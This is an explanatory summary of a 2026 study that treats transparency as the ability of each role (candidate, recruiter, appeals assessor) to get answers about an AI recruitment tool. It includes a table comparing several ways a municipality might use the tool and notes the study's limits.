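A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody in the organization knows the answer. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) therefore defines transparency through the questions that each role, such as job candidate or recruiter, legitimately needs answered. Each role has some general knowledge of how the process works and access to some of what happened in a particular case. A system is transparent to a role if this knowledge and access are enough to answer the role's questions.

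Brännström and colleagues tried this out on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality had not yet introduced. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers worked out who could answer which questions under the existing process and under three possible uses of the tool: handling only applications and basic requirements, also replacing the scoring by staff, or excluding everyone below a cut-off without any person looking at them. The table gives some of their judgments, and its last column covers candidates below the cut-off.

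| Question | Before the tool | Tool checks basic requirements | Tool scores | Tool excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: At what step did I drop out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my result? | Yes, through staff | Yes, through staff | Partly, through staff | Partly, through staff |
| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
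| Appeals assessor: Did staff follow the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The tool is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from how the municipality would use it. More automation doesn't always make things worse. The appeals assessor couldn't check the old procedure because staff had kept only personal notes of their meetings, while the tool at least keeps records.

The researchers made these judgments themselves from interviews and a model of the process, without testing them on rejected candidates. Their definition also leaves out whether a person would understand the answer, which the EU court considered essential. But it reveals gaps that a general promise of transparency would not reveal.

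The system, for example, collects all of a candidate's answers before scoring each one separately. A rejected candidate knows exactly what she said, but she may well imagine that the interviewer judged her as the conversation went along, as *Noosemia* would predict, so she may complain about the wrong thing. The appeals assessor can see her answers and scores. If strong answers got low scores, he can tell that something is odd but not why, because the tool sends some candidates' answers to human evaluators without marking which ones. Brännström and colleagues found that this missing information limited people in several roles. The provider could supply it by labelling each score as given by a person or a program, without anyone having to look inside the model.
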